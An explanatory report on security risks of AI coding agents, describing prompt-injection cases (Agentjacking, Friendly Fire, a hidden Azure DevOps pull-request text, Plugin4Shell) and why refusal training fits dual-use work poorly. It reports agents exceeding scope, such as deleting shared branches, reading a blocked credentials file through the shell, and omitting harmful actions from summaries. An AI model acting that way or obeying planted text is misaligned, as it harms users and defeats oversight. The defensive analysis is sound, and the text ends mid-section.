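# Security risks of AI agents that write and run code, and why refusal training fits dual-use tasks poorly

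## What is a coding agent, and how is a model trained to refuse?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read and edit files, run commands and call outside services until it has finished a programming job. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor. In 2026 these agents install software packages, run tests, reach the network and push code to shared repositories on their own. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, says many programmers let agents do this with the programmer's full permissions and very little oversight. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer's policy forbids. It was developed when models mostly answered questions, and it fits the work of coding agents less well.

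*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides these tools into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, programs such as the first GitHub Copilot completed code while a programmer typed. From 2022 to 2024, chat assistants such as ChatGPT wrote code on request, but a person had to paste it into the project and run it. Since 2024, agents have done both steps themselves. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, a chat assistant likewise responds with text "you must apply yourself", while an agent has tools that let it act.

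### One job through the loop

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in the file that handles logins. A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses this job as its worked example, and it is a good one because the job is ordinary.

The harness is the software around the model that passes it text, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. Before the model receives the developer's request, the harness adds other text to it, so the request is a small part of what the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's harness assembles. The model receives general instructions and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. Another message explains which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user. Any standing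 instructions follow, then the name of the current folder, and finally the request the developer typed. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

Some of the standing instructions come from rule files, which are project text files like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads when a session begins. Teams use them to record conventions, such as how to structure new code. Few people look at these files, even though they can steer the agent. OWASP warns that a malicious contribution to the project, or the agent itself, can alter a rule file and so influence every later session.

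The loop starts when the model outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to run the project's tests. The harness, not the model, runs the command in the shell, the text interface through which a user or program launches other programs. It adds the printed result, which shows that three tests failed, to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model. The model requests the login file and the test file, and the harness appends their contents. The model then requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. Its next output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop ends. Anthropic counts this as four turns. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says a single message can lead to hundreds.

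*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the cycle in symbols. The model reads a context *ctx* and proposes (*t*, **a**), a call to tool *t* with arguments **a**. The harness executes the proposal, obtains an observation *o*, and extends the context to *ctx* · *o*. The paper argues that the harness is the natural place to control effects because it performs all of them. The context is a single growing text, in which the developer's request sits beside code comments, test output and project rule files, any of which a stranger may have written. The paper treats the request, the system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the repository or from command output as untrusted. Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material the model reads, works because the model receives trusted and untrusted text together.

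An agent's tools differ greatly in what they let it do. Reading and editing files are fairly narrow operations. Running shell commands is the broadest permission, because an unrestricted command runs with the user's privileges and can use the network, install packages, rewrite a project's history or read secrets. Those secrets include credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a program act on someone's behalf in other systems. An agent may need no credentials to fix the login tests, but an unrestricted shell can read any that are stored in files the developer's account can open.

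The agent may also need to use systems outside the machine. For example, the bug report may be in an issue tracker, which the agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers the model extra tools and can also supply data and reusable prompt templates. The harness includes each MCP tool's name and description in the list of tools it sends to the model.

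One safeguard against a bad tool call is the approval prompt, where the harness pauses and asks the developer whether to go ahead. If the developer declines, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. These prompts are becoming rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, many probably by reflex. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's paid plans have by default used a classifier, a separate model that reviews actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

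The other answer is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. A sandbox does not depend on anyone's attention, but it restricts only the tools it covers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. So the test run in this example could take place inside the sandbox while the query to the issue tracker takes place outside it.

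### How refusal training works

Approval prompts and sandboxes control how an agent carries out a job. Developers try to teach it during training which jobs to accept and which to refuse.

To train a model to refuse, developers usually write a detailed policy document and then train the model on human and synthetic data derived from it, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI publishes its general policy as the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". For safety training, OpenAI also uses narrower rules. It sorts safety-related requests into categories such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, each with its own specification of what the model may and may not produce.

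Developers use the policy to create training examples. They write, collect or generate both permitted and prohibited requests, then pair the permitted ones with helpful answers and the prohibited ones with polite refusals. The examples should also include harmless requests that look alarming, because a model trained only on refusals tends towards over-refusal, declining requests that the policy should allow. People or other models then grade candidate answers against the policy.

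Developers use graded answers to train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer defines the desired behaviour, collects human judgements of answers, and trains a "reward model" on those judgements to supply the scores. The judgements are often comparisons between two answers to the same request, and some later preference-learning methods train the model directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model.

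*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a newer method, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. Engineers started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They put the relevant safety specification before each request and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. A grading model with access to the specification filtered the results. The engineers then removed the specification from each example and trained the model on what was left, so that it would learn to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the same grader supplying the reward. In older methods, developers use the policy only to label examples, and the model has to work out the rules from many of them. OpenAI reported that o1, the first model it trained this way, complied with fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones.

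The technique works, at least on the tests OpenAI chose, which were mostly conversations. But it relies on three assumptions that usually hold in a conversation and often don't in a coding job.

One assumption behind refusal training is that the request reveals the harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample from OpenAI's o3. The model fully answered a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when it was worded like an engineering exercise, but flatly refused when the wording was slightly more suggestive. Both requests sought the same information, so the model was responding to the apparent intent, and Linder and colleagues hold that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request alone. The difficulty is greatest for dual-use tasks, whose technical content is the same whether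 the purpose is legitimate or harmful. Developers have made some progress. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses where the risk emerges from the broader context and no single request states it. That helps when the context contains the deciding fact, but it often doesn't show, for example, whether a developer owns the server they want to test.

Refusal training also assumes that the harm lies in the answer. If someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, withholding the text withholds the help. But an agent can do damage through a tool call in the middle of a job and then finish with a harmless message. The method OpenAI used to replace strict refusal training in GPT-5 also has this gap. It judges what the model produces, with much less weight on what the user seems to intend, by scoring each response for safety and for helpfulness and multiplying the two scores.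 Yuan and colleagues computed both scores from the prompt and the final response. In the login job, the final response is one sentence about passing tests, and a grader given only that sentence would have no record of the commands that came before it. This limit is specific to that training set-up, since a developer can grade the whole sequence of actions.

The remaining assumption is that a single exchange is enough to judge harm. A user can deliberately exploit this assumption through decomposition, splitting a harmful job into steps that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues, whose own framework scores individual requests, concede that this kind of scoring is "necessary but not sufficient" because small contributions add up. An agent's work is split up even when nobody is hiding anything, because ordinary tasks consist of many small tool calls, few of which mean much on their own.

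### Three routes to harm

An agent can do harm because the user intends it, because an outsider arranges it, or because the agent goes beyond what anyone asked. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early agent that operated a web browser, makes this division by treating the user, the model and the website each as something that "might be misaligned". For a coding agent, the equivalent of the website is anything from outside that the model reads.

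When an outsider misdirects the agent, the user's request is innocent. The developer wanted passing tests, but text from someone else, in a project file or a command's output, led the agent to do something different. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Claude Code's new default, said this problem worries him more than accidental damage.

When a user asks for something harmful, such as breaking into someone else's system, the agent may do harm by understanding the request correctly and carrying it out well.

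The agent can also exceed its authorised scope without any prompting. That scope is the set of systems and actions permitted by the people entitled to decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic distinguishes such overeagerness from honest mistakes about what an action will affect, and from a model pursuing a goal of its own, which the company said it did not currently see in practice. OpenAI also found errors when it ran Operator, an early agent, without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. It counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance, five of them to some degree irreversible or possibly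 severe.

Developers designed refusal training for users who ask for harmful help, and OpenAI's safeguards for Operator reflect this. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful tasks, and it refused 97% of those in an internal test of agentic misuse. OpenAI relied mainly on confirmation prompts to limit the model's own mistakes, and estimated that they cut the risk by about 90%. It used separate training and a separate monitor against prompt injection.

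Refusals may still help a little on the other two routes. A model may decline a planted instruction if the action is obviously harmful no matter who asks for it. But an outsider can instead ask for an ordinary-looking edit to a source file, and a policy about forbidden requests gives the model no reason to decline that. Such a policy doesn't rule out deleting a branch either, since whether that does harm depends on whose branch it is and what the user had agreed to.

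## What does an agent with a shell, credentials and network access expose?

An agent with a shell has its user's privileges because its commands run under the developer's account. The operating system decides whether to open a file or start a program by checking which account made the request. Bouras and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning that naming a resource is enough to act on it. In the login job, the shell that ran the tests could also have opened every other project on the disk.

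Permission to run commands is the broadest partly because it includes most of the others. If a developer blocks the file-reading tool from opening a secrets file, the shell may still open it. Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor attacked Google's coding tool Antigravity. The project's settings blocked Antigravity's file tools from opening a credentials file. The Gemini model's reasoning mentioned the restriction, and the model then read the file through the shell.

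A command can also do more than its name suggests. Bouras and colleagues point out that running a project's tests runs the project's code too, because the test program loads it. Installing a package brings in code from a stranger, which can then use the developer's files and network connection.

An agent's credentials extend the exposure to other machines. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, note that programmers need elevated privileges for their work, so an attacker who takes over an agent on a laptop may be able to move from there to live systems. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes an attack that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active coding-assistant session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package containing malware that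 collected access tokens, secrets and source code. The attacker then released a self-spreading program that reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories.

### The same instruction in three tools

Suppose an AI tool is given the text of a web page that contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to a stranger. A chatbot without tools has only the text its user pasted in, so at worst it gives bad advice, which does no harm until the user follows it. A code completer might suggest a line that would leak the passwords, but a programmer would have to accept and run it. Maloyan and Namiot describe the attacks on early completion tools as limited to poisoning their training data or manipulating their output. An agent with a shell, credentials and network access can find the passwords and send them itself while the developer waits for it to fix a bug.

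The exposure comes from the tools and data a system can use, so a product sold as a chatbot can have the same problem. In July 2026 Willison wrote about a security hole that Ayush Paul had found in the Claude chat assistant, which can remember facts about its user and open web pages. Paul got it to reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the web addresses it visited. Anthropic has since closed the hole. The leak was small because the assistant had little to reveal, whereas a coding agent on a developer's machine usually has much more.

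### Four trust boundaries

Maloyan and Namiot set out four boundaries that a secure coding agent would have to maintain. The most familiar is the boundary between user and agent, which means that the user's instructions should outrank anything the agent reads from outside. When this boundary fails, a stranger who can post a bug report can choose the agent's next task, and the agent carries it out using its own account on the developer's machine.

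To maintain the boundary between agent and tool, the agent must treat a tool's results as information and never as orders. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which the agent read a public issue containing planted instructions and followed them, using the same server to read private repositories. The developer had given the server an access token covering all of those repositories, and the server required no confirmation before each read, so every read was authorised even though the developer had requested none of them.

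Tools should also be unable to interfere with one another, but this is hard to guarantee with MCP because the harness puts the descriptions of all connected tools into one list for the model. A description supplied by one server can affect how the agent uses another server's tool, or get the agent to pass along private data that the job doesn't require. A developer who connects a trusted database tool and an unknown weather tool gives the weather tool's publisher some influence over how the agent uses the database. Maloyan and Namiot also list "rug pulls", in which a tool changes its behaviour after the user has approved it. Gumbley and Ryan, writing when coding agents were still new, warned that MCP by default lacked authentication and any check on a tool's integrity.

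Altered rule files, saved memories and startup settings can all carry an attack across the last boundary, which separates one session from the next. Malware can cross it without the agent's help. Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, also involved in the Mandiant case, has altered the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code so that the malware runs when a session starts or a folder opens. Removing the package that brought in the malware may not help, because the altered settings are stored elsewhere.

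### The confused deputy

Bouras and colleagues classify these attacks as a confused-deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority misuses. In a coding agent, the harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files and commands those privileges act on. Anyone who influences the model's choice can use those privileges.

Their example is close to the login job. A malicious test prints an official-looking note with an instruction to replace a key in a source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who could use it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The agent has permission to edit source files because it needs it to make repairs, and this file is an ordinary one. A rule against opening secrets or contacting unknown addresses would not stop the edit.

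Stronger passwords and identity checks do little against this attack because the developer did log in and start the agent. An identity check correctly passes, and the attack still succeeds. To prevent it, access control would have to depend on whose purpose each action serves, which an operating system normally doesn't record.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content lets an attacker influence the agent, but the attacker can steal private data only if the agent can also access it and send it out.

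A developer can easily assemble this combination by accident, for example by connecting one tool that reads email and another that fetches web pages, each of which seems reasonable alone. Willison's example of a single tool that meets all three conditions is the GitHub server described above, which could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes that other people can see). Companies usually respond to reports of this problem by closing the outgoing channel in their own product, but they can't do this for tools that a user has combined.

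An agent might have a shell with network access, a web browser and an MCP connection to a public issue tracker. It reads three kinds of material that strangers can write: third-party packages, bug reports and web pages. It can reach three kinds of private data: unpublished source code, stored credentials and customer records in a test database. It can also send data out in three ways, through the shell, the browser or a comment on the issue tracker.

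An agent with *u* untrusted inputs, *p* private data stores and *o* outgoing channels has *u* × *p* × *o* possible routes. Here that is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The counts multiply because all the material enters one context, so text from any input can influence what the agent does with any data and any channel.

| Set-up | Untrusted inputs | Private data | Outgoing channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
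| All tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Browser removed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Browser removed, shell cut off from the network | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| As above, and issue tracker made read-only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the browser takes away one outgoing channel and leaves 18 routes. Web pages remain an input because the shell can still download them. Also cutting off the shell's network access removes web pages and another outgoing channel, which leaves six routes. Only the final change brings the count to zero, and the agent can still read bug reports, edit code and run tests that don't need the network.

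The developer could also eliminate the risk by removing all the private data or all the untrusted material, but a coding agent with no source code or no outside packages would be of little use. Willison therefore recommends cutting the outgoing channel, which usually limits the agent least. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing network requests but isn't designed to keep planted instructions out of what the model reads, so those instructions can still make its answers wrong.

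The count does not measure how likely each route is, and it weights a stolen draft the same as a stolen cloud key. It also requires a complete list of channels, which is hard to produce. By default, Antigravity's browser could visit only approved sites, but Willison reports that the approved list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar gap because its list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor showed that an attacker could get the agent to upload files through that API to the attacker's account.

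Even the zero in the table needs a qualification, because Bouras and colleagues note that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. An agent with no outgoing channel could copy a password into a project file, which the developer might then publish. The trifecta also doesn't cover sabotage, since the edit to the login key needs no outgoing channel.

### Flaws in the surrounding software

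In the examples so far, every component worked as its makers intended, but coding agents also have ordinary software bugs. Combined with a misled model, these bugs can make old features dangerous. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 such vulnerabilities over six months and named the collection IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the editor in which a programmer writes and runs code. The flaws affected products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline, and 24 received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

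The attacks combined planted instructions, tool calls that needed no approval, and a legitimate feature of the editor. For example, some editors automatically fetch a reference file from the network when a project file mentions it. This was fairly harmless when only the programmer wrote project files, but if an agent can write them too, an attacker can use the editor's request to send private data out, even if the agent has no network tool of its own. Other flaws let an agent change project settings so that the editor launched an attacker's program. Marzouk said the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model".

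Copilot could edit the settings that controlled its own approvals. According to Maloyan and Namiot, it had write access to its configuration folder by default, and its makers had not treated the approval setting as sensitive. An attacker who got Copilot to make one change there could turn off confirmation for every later tool call. The attack also crossed the session boundary, because confirmation stayed off. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to explicitly enable automatic approval.

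According to The Hacker News, Anthropic responded to the reports about Claude Code with a security warning to users. The outlet also reported a separate flaw in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. At startup, the tool ran commands listed in a project's MCP settings without asking for permission, so an attacker who could alter those settings could run commands without deceiving the model.

*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a way to bypass approval in six products, using files that are really links to other files. In August 2026, researchers showed that one malicious GitHub issue could lead to stolen credentials in automated workflows built on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, but eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding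 Agents* warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes flaws in the browsers inside five tools, including Cursor, Codex and Claude Desktop, that could expose credentials and local files to a malicious page.

Most of these are demonstrations by researchers, which don't establish how often criminals use the methods. There is some evidence of real attacks on related software. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had seen several groups exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to steal credentials and install malware.

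### Skills, plugins and Plugin4Shell

Developers often extend an agent with add-ons written by other people. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that teaches the agent a kind of task, and a plugin is a package that may add tools or other functions. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a 2026 disclosure from a company that sells security products for agent add-ons, notes that plugins inherit the agent's permissions by default. A malicious plugin therefore starts with the employee's access and doesn't need to bypass any further security barrier.

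Estimates of the danger vary with what researchers count. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of the skills examined had at least one critical problem, such as malware, planted instructions or exposed secrets. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or roughly one in 600. The figures are compatible because a skill can have a critical problem, such as a carelessly exposed password, without being malicious. A low share of malicious skills is only partly reassuring, because a single popular one can reach many machines. AIR says it built a malicious skill as a test and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

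Pinning is the usual protection against a plugin that turns malicious later. A marketplace reviews one version of the code and records its commit hash, a string that identifies that version. The agent should then install only that version, even if the plugin's owner publishes a new one.

Plugin4Shell, which AIR disclosed on 17 September 2026, bypassed plugin pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a normal installation. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on the machine without the user clicking anything.

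The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, so a stranger who could only post a bug report couldn't have carried out the attack. AIR argues that getting this control is easier than it sounds. In earlier work, it counted 925 skills in use whose repositories had been open to takeover, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but the check was missing, and two of the largest developers added it to their products.

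Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and OpenAI in version 0.146.0 of Codex. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot. Google chose not to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, and directed users to Antigravity. The fix is short. After downloading a plugin, the agent compares the code with the pinned version and stops if they differ. A marketplace can't fully replace this check, because installation happens on the user's machine. Better refusal training would not have helped, because the flaw was in the installer and the model had no decision to make.

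## How can text that an agent reads turn it against its user?

Unlike Plugin4Shell, prompt injection works only if the model makes a mistake. The model receives the developer's request and a stranger's planted text in the same form, and only its training leads it to treat them differently.

### One stream of tokens

A language model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. If *s* is the system prompt, *u* the developer's request and *d* the material from outside, the model estimates

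P(next token | *s* · *u* · *d*)

where the dots join the texts end to end. The model builds each tool call from these predictions, one token at a time. Anyone who controls part of *d* therefore controls part of the input to every later decision, and nothing in the calculation records whether *u* or *d* led to a particular tool call.

Markers in the sequence show where each message begins and which role it has, and a harness can stop outsiders from forging them by converting any imitation into ordinary text. But a marker is only a token, and it changes the model's behaviour only as far as training has taught the model to respond to it. An operating system, by contrast, enforces a file permission whatever the file contains. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, conclude that the root cause of prompt injection is "architectural, not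 behavioral".

*Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, named indirect prompt injection. Until then, most discussion of prompt injection concerned users who typed instructions to override a chatbot's own. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, an attacker can plant instructions in them without access to the conversation. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code completion, and warned that attackers could use it to steal data and control a model's calls to other services. Coding agents can now also run shell commands, which an attacker could try to control in the same way.

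### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language that many programs use to retrieve records from a database. If a website looks up customers by name and pastes whatever a visitor types into its SQL query, a visitor who types part of a command can change what the query does.

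The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the query with a gap where the name belongs, and the database determines what operation to perform. The program then sends the name separately, and the database compares it with its records but never runs it as a command. This works for any name, including ones the programmer didn't anticipate.

A language model has no equivalent of that first step, in which the operation is fixed before the data is filled in. It interprets the text and chooses the action in the same calculation. A developer can put quotation marks or warning labels around outside material, but the model reads those too, and whether they work depends on its training and the rest of the text.

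The data a coding agent reads is also supposed to affect what it does next, whereas a customer's name should never change what a database query does. The agent should respond to a failed test, a compiler warning, or a note that the project needs a particular version of a library. Even a model with a separate input for outside material would have to let that material influence its actions, and somebody would still have to specify which influences were acceptable.

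### Why coding agents are vulnerable

An instruction inside an email looks out of place to an assistant that only has to summarise the email. But software projects are full of instructions that an agent should follow, such as installation steps in the documentation, coding rules in rule files, and the fixes that error messages often recommend.

Suppose the login project came with a note telling developers to run a certain script before the tests. If the script prepares a test database, an agent that ignores the note will probably fail at its job. But an attacker could use the same wording to get the agent to run a script that steals passwords. Liu and colleagues observe that the planted text doesn't need to contain malware and can use neutral language that an agent will take for a project requirement.

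Microsoft (2026), in a guide to securing agents, says an agent cannot distinguish its owner's legitimate instruction from a malicious one inserted by an "upstream maintainer", someone who looks after software that the agent or project depends on. The malicious instruction can therefore come from people whose work the developer has good reason to use.

Malicious instructions can be almost anywhere. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in the code editor Windsurf that let instructions in a filename reach the model, and another in Cursor that did the same for instructions in a chat message. They also cite Snyk's study of agent skills, in which 91% of the confirmed malicious skills combined planted instructions with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

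An agent's competence also helps the attacker. Conventional malware follows a fixed script and may fail on an unfamiliar machine. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker only had to plant instructions to find cloud credentials. The agent began with an inefficient search and then improved it without further guidance.

Where an agent reads malicious text also affects how often it obeys. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which agents read identical malicious text in a debugging file, a log, or the feedback a program returned when the agent used it. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attacker's instruction in 8.9% of trials when it was in the file, 35.6% when it was in the log, and 93.3% when it was in the feedback. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent that has just caused an error looks for a way to fix it, and the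 planted text seems to offer one. The experiment used one small research harness and three harmful actions, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the increase is very large for both models.

Fu and colleagues explain the weakness by distinguishing the authority to report a problem from the authority to change something in response. A testing service has the authority to report its own failures, including one it attributes to the permissions on a developer's file, but not to change that file. A coding agent routinely treats the authority to report as the authority to make changes, because debugging consists largely of reading reports and acting on them.

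### Agentjacking

In June 2026 Tenet Security disclosed an attack that starts with a false bug report sent to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Websites that use Sentry publish the key used to submit reports, so anyone can send one. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the company's researchers made instructions planted in a report look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent read the false report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. The code could access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

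Tenet found that the agentjacking attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a usable public key, but some may never have connected an agent to Sentry. Its controlled tests, in which more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors, are better evidence of the danger.

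According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. Sentry has a reasonable case, because a service that accepts reports from the public can't easily tell which are honest. Tenet itself describes the flaw as "a limitation of the models themselves". But Sentry's server also passed a stranger's words to the agent in the same format as its own advice, and Sentry could change that.

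Tenet later found the same weakness in other monitoring services. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes a case involving Cloudflare, whose firewall protects websites. The firewall correctly blocked the attacker's request, but its record of the request included the planted text, which the agent then read. Security logs are therefore untrusted too, at least where they repeat what an attacker sent.

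### A repository with no malicious code

Later that month, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, published an attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running, and the project's set-up notes and an error message contain misleading text. Claude Code follows the notes, hits the error and applies the recommended fix, which brings in harmful code from outside the repository. The attacker gains an interactive shell under the developer's account, with access to any keys stored in its environment.

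Hall and Engelbrecht write that Claude Code never decided to open a shell; "It decided to fix an error." Their claim that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack, because the harmful code is never in the repository, is too strong. A careful reviewer could notice that the set-up process runs something it has just fetched, even without knowing what it will be. Still, many legitimate installers do this, and a person in a hurry could have followed the same notes with the same result. With an agent, though, the developer may never look at the individual steps.

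Hall and Engelbrecht report that Anthropic did not respond. They recommend that agents show the developer everything a set-up command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads.

### Friendly Fire

An agent asked to check suspicious software for security problems can be tricked into letting an attacker execute code on the machine it is using. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed this in *Friendly Fire*. Its researchers modified a copy of an open-source library so that the documentation presented a malicious program as one of the project's normal security checks. When asked to test the library's security, the agents examined the program, judged it safe and ran it.

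The attack needed no plugins, MCP servers or special settings. The researchers designed it for Claude Code, where it worked with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked unchanged on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products were using a classifier to approve actions automatically, and neither asked anyone for approval before the attack ran. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither model found it.

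Anthropic had already issued three patches in six months for attacks that used project configuration files. Those files directly control the agent's software, so Anthropic can require the user's approval before they take effect. Requiring approval for ordinary documentation would be much harder, because nearly every project has it and agents need to read it.

The AI Now Institute suggests that such attacks may cancel out the benefits of using AI for cyber defence. One demonstration can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how many real flaws agents find or how often attackers set traps for them. But it does show that asking a model to inspect suspicious code doesn't protect against that code, even when the model has been told that the purpose is security.

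### The Azure DevOps case

In July 2026 the company Manifold Security published an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The attack planted text in a pull request's description that an agent could read but people could not see in a browser. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, explains that an agent reading such text could use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

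The person who reviews a change often has access to more projects than the person who proposed it. In Manifold's demonstration, a reviewer asked an agent to look at the pull request. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post from the security company Secure.com, the agent started a software release in a project the attacker had no right to use, read a confidential wiki page, and posted the page's contents where the attacker could see them. The planted text included an instruction to leave all this out of the agent's summary. Manifold confirmed the attack on Claude Code and on GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

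Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting, which places markers around untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data. Its Azure DevOps server applied the markers to wiki pages and the output of automated builds, but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix by 22 July. Marking pull request descriptions as well would close this gap, although the defence would still depend on the model treating the marked text as data.

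### Why refusal training seldom helps

The developers in these cases made innocent requests for a bug fix, a working installation, a security check and a code review. The harmful tool calls looked routine too, because agents regularly install packages, run project scripts, read internal pages and post comments.

Models sometimes refuse when a planted instruction is blatant. The AI Now Institute reports that the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, added undisclosed instructions for coding agents to delete work. Claude Code detected them and stopped, but some other agents did not. Because agents can detect explicit commands, the institute's own researchers instead used documentation that would lead the agent to choose the malicious program as part of its review.

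Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested commercial products instead of their research harness. Codex and Claude Code resisted several attacks that openly mentioned sensitive commands or files, but others that resembled routine maintenance still worked. Rewriting several of the blocked attacks in more general diagnostic language restored much of their success. The requested action had not changed, so the products must have been reacting in part to how alarming the text looked. Refusal training has the same weakness with users. For example, OpenAI's o3 refused one version of a question about pyrotechnics and answered another.

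Fu and colleagues found that adding general security warnings to the prompt did little to stop the attacks. Explicit bans on certain operations worked much better, but agents then also refused a considerable amount of legitimate work. Changing a file's permissions, for example, may be the attacker's goal in one project and the correct repair in another, so a rule based only on the operation will be wrong in one of them.

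### Ranking the sources of instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to weigh an instruction by where it came from. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The system prompt ranks highest, then the user's messages, then web pages and tool results. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking source.

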